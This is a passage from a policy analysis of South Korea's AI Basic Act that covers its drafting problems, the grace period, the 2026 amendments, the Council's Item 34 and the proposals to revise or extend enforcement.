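But some of the problems were visible in the text. Park told the ministry in 2021 that the EU's approach was precautionary rather than risk-based. Park also warned that a single law for all sectors would apply rules to the wrong systems, such as fairness standards where the danger was physical. The ministry could have acted on this advice without waiting to see what happened in Europe, so haste seems to have mattered more here than the lack of a foreign example.

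The AI Basic Act is also harder to avoid than the real-name rule was, because it copies Europe. A company that withdraws its hiring tool from South Korea to escape the rules will eventually face stricter ones in Europe. The Act may be early, but it is unlikely to remain as isolated as the real-name rule or the network fees.

The Act's penalties are far milder than prison or a fine of 10% of revenue, so the Act is less likely to frighten companies. But the real-name rule had the same maximum fine as the Act, 30 million won, and the regulator could impose it only on a site that had defied an order. The rule still changed how most large South Korean sites worked, because they obeyed it. A low fine mainly protects companies that break a rule, and does little to limit the harm from a bad rule that everyone obeys.

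The more important difference is what each law makes companies do. The real-name rule made sites collect and store identity numbers, and once thieves had copied them, nobody could undo the damage. The AI Basic Act mostly requires notices, labels, risk plans, human supervision and records. These may waste time or fail to protect people, but officials can withdraw a useless requirement without leaving millions of people exposed. Mistakes in the Act should therefore be easier to correct, if officials choose to do so.

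Mok's comparison is strongest on drafting, although Mok doesn't develop it this way. Both laws used the word "user" carelessly, and both regulators tried to fix the wording through interpretation. The communications regulator decided that the real-name rule applied only to people who posted, although the law's definition also included readers. The Court treated this narrow reading as evidence that the law was too broad. The science ministry now relies on its own readings to decide who counts as a user of AI and how few systems are high-impact. The constitutional questions are different, since the real-name rule directly restricted speech, but a court could take a similar view of a law that seems reasonable only because the ministry reads it narrowly.

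The history of the real-name rule also gives companies some reason to doubt that light regulation will stay light. The government roughly quadrupled the number of sites under that rule within a year by changing a decree. It did so after a series of suicides shocked the public and before anyone had shown that the original version worked. It can also add fields to the Act's high-impact list by decree. If it did that after an AI accident, before learning how the existing duties work in practice, Mok's warning would fit the Act much better than it does now.

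## Revising the law after it took effect

South Korea began revising the AI Basic Act before it took effect and is still revising it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A government facing this "Collingridge dilemma" can legislate early and correct its mistakes later, or wait for evidence while habits and harms set in.

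South Korea has had cases that support both sides. The chatbot iLuda went offline within two weeks of its launch in 2021 because of its abusive language, and no AI law was needed to remove it. The Stimson Center recounts that in 2024, Telegram users made sexually explicit AI images, mostly of underage girls. Nobody can fully withdraw such images once they have spread.

A company may have to redo work whether lawmakers regulate now or wait. Suppose a firm sells loan-scoring software to banks and spends 60 million won on plans, records and explanations that meet today's rules. If the Assembly then decides that these must protect loan applicants and not banks, the firm might have to redo a third of the work, for 20 million won. If lawmakers instead wait three years before regulating, the firm avoids that cost but may have to add record-keeping to software its customers already use. At 2 million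 won per bank, that would cost 10 million won with five customers and 80 million with forty. The figures are invented to illustrate that the choice depends on how likely the early rules are to change and how far the product spreads in the meantime.

### The failed bill to delay enforcement

On 17 April 2025, less than four months after the Assembly passed the Act, Hwang Jung-a and 13 other lawmakers introduced a bill to delay enforcement by three years. Hwang is one of the few former scientists on the Assembly's science committee. According to Park, critics feared that enforcing the Act too soon would confuse the market and leave South Korea out of step with other countries, which were turning to lighter rules.

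The bill would have moved the Act's start to January 2029. Under the EU's timetable at the time, South Korea could by then have studied more than two years of European experience with high-risk rules. Even after the EU's later postponement, it could have studied about 13 months of experience with the rules on hiring and lending. But South Korea would have gone three more years without the Act's notices and labels, and lawmakers could have delayed it again.

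The bill did not win enough support in the committee. On 2 July 2025, the science ministry publicly denied reports that it had decided on a three-year deferral. The National Human Rights Commission then wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly about postponing the regulatory provisions. Park describes the letter as an objection, although in the title of its 1 September statement the Commission said only that postponement "must be carefully reviewed". The early start did little for the people the Commission wanted to protect, because the ministry's later guidelines gave job applicants and patients almost nothing they could enforce.

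### Changing the Act without amending it

The ministry preferred to adjust the Act through the decree and guidelines. In January 2025, it set up a task force of about 80 experts and assigned four agencies to draft five guidelines. The Stimson Center notes that the ministry planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June but didn't publish it until September. Companies therefore lost more than two months of an already short preparation period.

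The ministry made the law much narrower. It mostly confined the high-impact class to fully automated systems, and it treated companies that buy AI tools as users to protect instead of operators with duties. The ministry can make changes this way quickly and reverse them just as quickly.

But a ministry can't rewrite a statute, and some of the new rules fit the Act's text badly. The Act requires operators to notify users in advance, but the decree accepts a general disclosure, for instance on packaging or in the terms of use. Park doubts that this satisfies the Act. The guidelines also recommend that developers gather the opinions of affected people every three or six months, although a developer that sells only to companies usually has no contact with them.

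The guidelines do not bind the courts either. Park thinks the Act's phrase for operators that work "by use of" somebody else's AI describes employers and hospitals more naturally than developers and resellers. A court that agreed could impose duties on companies that the ministry had said had none. South Korean courts sometimes reject a regulator's reading of the law. The communications regulator sanctioned Facebook for rerouting South Korean users' connections in a way that made the service worse, which it treated as a breach of telecoms law. In December 2023, the Supreme Court disagreed and cancelled the sanctions.

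The ministry states in its guidance on impact assessments that it will modify the guidance once the EU issues its template for similar assessments. That should eventually help companies that sell in both markets, but a company that follows the guidance now can expect to redo some of the work. Park asks why the ministry wanted the Act to take effect unfinished, before the EU's law fully applied.

### What the grace period suspends

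The grace period began as a compromise between enforcing the Act on time and delaying it. The September 2025 draft mentioned a possible period of guidance, and by November the ministry had settled on at least a year without fines. The Stimson Center attributes the decision to calls for delay and to the EU's trouble keeping to its timetable.

The grace period leaves the law's duties in force but suspends most of the consequences of violating them, whereas a delay would have suspended the duties themselves. Normally the ministry can investigate when it learns of a possible violation or receives a complaint, as DLA Piper explains. Until at least January 2027, it investigates only significant cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. The exception for human rights abuses could be broad, since a tool that rejects applicants because of their sex arguably violates their rights.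 No investigation under either exception appears to have become public.

The nationwide local elections of June 2026 fell within the grace period, so an AI company that left realistic fakes of candidates unlabelled ran little risk under the Act. The separate ban on election deepfakes still applied.

The grace period gives companies a reason to wait. The seller of loan-scoring software could postpone its 60 million won of work without risking a fine. If it thinks an amendment has an even chance of passing, it would save 10 million won on average by waiting for the final rules. A firm that prepares early pays more than one that does nothing, unless its customers demand proof of compliance. The grace period also leaves the ministry's interpretations of the law untested in court, because companies have little to challenge without orders and fines.

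### The amendments of 2026

The Assembly has already amended the Act, and it passed the first amendment before the Act took effect. Lawmakers approved it on 31 December 2025, and the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act came into force. According to DLA Piper, it:

- gave the National AI Strategy Council its present name, more members and a wider mandate
- defined "training data"
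- let universities and companies set up AI research institutes with the ministry's approval
- strengthened the protection of "AI-vulnerable" groups in impact assessments

Further provisions took effect on 21 July. Edaily reports that public bodies must now give priority consideration to AI products and services when buying, and that the new rules include support for AI-vulnerable groups. The government amended the decree on 20 July to specify the details. If public bodies favour AI products in general, the Act's older preference for products with an impact assessment may matter less, which would weaken one of the few incentives to do an assessment.

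Another amendment followed in October. It requires government-supported projects that build AI training data to share the data through a public platform called AI Hub, according to Lee Kyung-tae (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*. It also provides a legal basis for a single service that shows where public and private data are held.

These changes show that the Assembly can amend the Act quickly when the subject is promotion, data or organisation. Only the clause on vulnerable groups affects the disputed duties, and it strengthens an assessment that companies merely have to "endeavor" to make. None of the changes alters who counts as a user or an operator, or which effects count as significant.

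### Item 34 of the action plan

The Council has asked for exactly those changes. Item 34 of the 99 tasks in its national AI action plan deals with the Act. The Council published the plan in draft in December 2025 and finalised it on 25 February 2026. The Act provides the Council's legal basis, so the criticism comes from inside the government.

The introduction to Item 34, which Park translates, welcomes the Act's support for industry but finds that the regulatory provisions and draft rules "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". It adds that developers should have had enough time between the final rules and the start date to invest in safety. The Council considered deferring the Act but decided against it for practical reasons, including the need to consult the Assembly. It settled for what it called a second-best approach of listing the needed corrections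 and making them after the Act took effect.

The Council told the ministry to amend the Act on four points. The third column below compares these points with the bills Ahn described in August 2026.

| Subject | Change the Council ordered | Bills by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Replace "user" with "affected person" | None described |
| Who has duties | Divide them clearly among developers, distributors and deployers | One, for labels only |
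| Developers' responsibility for later uses | Set its limits | None described, apart from security rules for AI agents |
| Notices and labels | Improve the provisions | Two |

The Council also ordered changes to the decree and guidelines, which don't need the Assembly's approval. The ministry is to:

- exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact class
- say who is responsible after somebody substantially modifies a system
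- adjust the duties for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run
- lighten the duties of resellers, especially those that concern how customers use a system
- simplify records and reports, and remove requirements that are technically unworkable

Open-weight models show why some of these changes are urgent. The current guidelines expect developers to contact the companies that build on their models and give them information and training, but a developer that publishes a model on a public website may not know who has downloaded it.

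Park helped draft the prototype of Item 34, so the item is not independent support for Park's criticism. Alice Oh, a prominent computer scientist who chaired the Council's global cooperation division, also played a large part in shaping it. Still, the whole Council adopted the text. The Council answers to a president who wants South Korea to be a leading AI power, and it had little reason to embarrass the government over a law that was about to take effect.

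### What Park would change

By January 2026, the ministry had formed a task force to amend the Act, though Park is unsure how much of Item 34 will survive in a final bill. Park proposes five changes:

1. Developers would have duties that depend on the intended purpose of their system. Companies that make or distribute general-purpose models would be exempt from the high-impact rules.
2. Developers would no longer have to supervise systems that other companies run. For systems where safety is at stake, they would still have to build in the means for a human to intervene.
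3. Deployers would carry out impact assessments, with the duty limited at first to public bodies. A separate law already requires public bodies to do this from 28 February 2027.
4. Deployers would tell affected people that they use AI, and the duty would cover fewer systems.
5. The ministry would set general principles for labels, and the agencies for each sector would adapt them. Visible watermarks would no longer be compulsory, and developers and platforms would cooperate voluntarily on invisible ones.

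The fourth change would help the rejected job applicant most, who would at least learn that software was involved in the decision. But a private employer would not have to assess the tool's effect on applicants, and the tool's supplier would no longer have to monitor how it performed in use. Park expects sector-specific laws to fill the gap. That may work for medical devices, which already have detailed safety rules, but for hiring it depends on other ministries writing rules they may not want to write.

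These proposals also face the problem that originally led the ministry to protect users. Replacing "user" with "affected person" is a small change in wording, but someone must then owe that person a duty. If it is the deployer, every employer, bank and hospital that relies on AI for important decisions comes under the Act. Busan Ilbo reported that large companies already object to rules for their internal AI. If the duty stays with the developer, it falls on a company that has no dealings with the applicant. Civic groups and the Council agree on whom the Act should protect, but lawmakers still have to decide who should owe the duty.

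### The bills and the November principles

Lawmakers have filed plenty of amendments, though apparently none that carries out Item 34 as a whole. Of the nine bills that Ahn counted in the summer of 2026, seven had gone to the science committee and two were still open for public notice. Besides the bills on labelling and on AI that manages workers, they include these:

- Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party wants the government to designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety.
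- Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party would make companies fix in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do, and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems.
- Lee Hoon-ki, also of the Democratic Party, would state in law that developers may train AI on data that is not personal.

The bills on agents and dangerous models cover technology that has advanced a great deal since the Assembly passed the Act. They support the case for revising the law as lawmakers learn more. But they would add duties while companies are still asking what their existing duties mean.

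The Council is more worried about the growing number of AI bills overall. Between the opening of the present Assembly in 2024 and 19 October 2026, about 29 months, lawmakers and the government filed 477 bills that mention AI. The previous Assembly received 170 in four years, so the monthly rate is now about 4.7 times as high, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Many of these bills may mention AI only in passing, and most will probably fail.

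On 6 November, the Council adopted principles for this legislation. Under these, ministries should use the Act and other existing laws where they can, and amend those or their decrees before proposing a separate new law. Defence and national security are an exception, because the Act does not cover them. The Council also allowed for new laws in fields like AI data centres, where it thinks speed matters for competitiveness. It wants to clarify existing standards for companies instead of adding duties. It also wants the government to legislate quickly if AI misuse poses a real threat to people's lives, safety or basic rights that existing laws can't deal with.

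The principles should help companies by reducing the number of overlapping laws they have to follow. They also move towards Park's advice that ministries should adapt the laws of their own sectors under the Council's coordination. The Council will check how ministries apply the principles, but it has no similar power over lawmakers. The government formally initiates only about 6% of South Korea's laws, according to an OECD figure that Park cites. Its influence is larger than that because ministries often have lawmakers introduce their bills, but individual lawmakers can still propose whatever they like.

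The principles also conflict somewhat with Item 34. An employer that must start telling applicants about its software would call this a new duty, while a civic group would say it only corrects a law that protects the wrong party. If the Council takes "clarify rather than add" literally, it could block the most important change it asked for in February.

More revision is likely. The Council has set up a task force on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to identify ten additions to the action plan by June 2027.

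### Improving through use, or unfinished

Supporters can say the Act is improving through use. The judiciary committee's chair had wanted to pass the bill first and fix gaps later, and officials have since softened the rules, answered companies' questions and held back fines. MLex's *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, published before the Act took effect, is less favorable. Park agrees with it, concluding that South Korea ended up with "premature enforcement of an unfinished regulatory framework".

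The timing of the criticism mostly supports Park. The Council published its draft plan in December 2025, and the Assembly passed the first amendment on 31 December. The Act was not yet in force, so neither could have drawn on experience with it. The confusion over users, the single category of operator and the repeated labelling clause could be seen in the text itself, and another year of drafting might have fixed them.

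Labelling is the best example of early regulation working roughly as it is supposed to. Companies tried the rule and reported a problem, and lawmakers considered a narrower fix. Jo reported in September 2026 that companies found invisible watermarks hardly worth using because of the extra notice that must go with them. A legal expert told Jo that the duty should fall on model developers, which have the technical means to add such marks. The committee then had before it a bill to divide the duty between developers and service companies.

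Nothing similar has happened with high-impact AI. Park reports that in January 2026 the ministry said few uses of AI other than highly automated self-driving cars qualified as high-impact. The ministry has largely refrained from enforcing the duties since. Officials have collected many questions about the definition but have learned little about whether risk plans or human supervisors prevent harm. For these rules, South Korea has therefore faced some of the drawbacks of acting early without gaining much evidence. Its remaining advantage is that few companies have built systems around the rules, so changing them now would still cause fairly little disruption.

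### When the grace period ends

The minimum grace period runs out in January 2027. On 8 December 2026, the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend it. The extension was one of 169 regulatory changes that the federation proposed to a presidential committee on regulation, the Office for Government Policy Coordination and the finance ministry. Kim Si-so (2026) reports in *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"* that the federation wants the government to clarify vague rules before imposing penalties.

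The federation argues that companies still don't know exactly how to meet the notice and labelling duties. It also points out that the ministry has not finalised its detailed notice on Article 34, which covers measures such as risk plans and human supervision. An AI developer quoted in its report warned that companies building to the provisional standards may have to rebuild their systems when the standards change. Smaller firms have similar worries, and only 2% of the startups in the 2025 survey had a response plan under way.

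The government had not announced a decision when the federation made its request. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon came closest to answering in September, when he wrote that South Korea could not risk slowing down AI but needed brakes that work. He also promised to carry through the preparations for enforcing the Act, as Ahn reported in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* (2026). This sounds more like a plan to enforce the law than to delay it again, but Bae was responding to the international debate about slowing AI and did not mention the grace period.

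The federation is right about Article 34, but the danger to companies is smaller than it suggests, because an order would come before any fine. The harder case is a company that honestly decides its product is not high-impact and so gives no notice, because the ministry could fine it directly over a definition that specialists still dispute.

The case for an extension is weaker for the other duties. A company that finds the rules on invisible watermarks confusing can use a visible label instead. The thresholds for appointing a domestic representative are mostly plain numbers. The Stimson Center recommends phased enforcement in place of a general extension, and the state of the rules in December 2026 suggests how the government could divide it:

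| Duty | State of the rules | Reasonable start for penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing a domestic representative | Mostly numerical thresholds in the decree | January 2027 |
| Telling users about generative AI | Decree lists acceptable forms of notice | January 2027 |
| Labelling realistic fakes | Method clear, but a bill may change who does what | January 2027, for obvious violations |
| Giving notice of high-impact AI and taking the Article 34 measures | Definition disputed, detailed notice not final | A fixed time after the final notice |

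Tying the last date to the final notice would give developers the preparation time the Council said they should have had. It would also push the ministry to finish writing the high-impact rules, because it could not enforce them until it did. A general extension of another year would do neither, and companies might well ask for another in December 2027.
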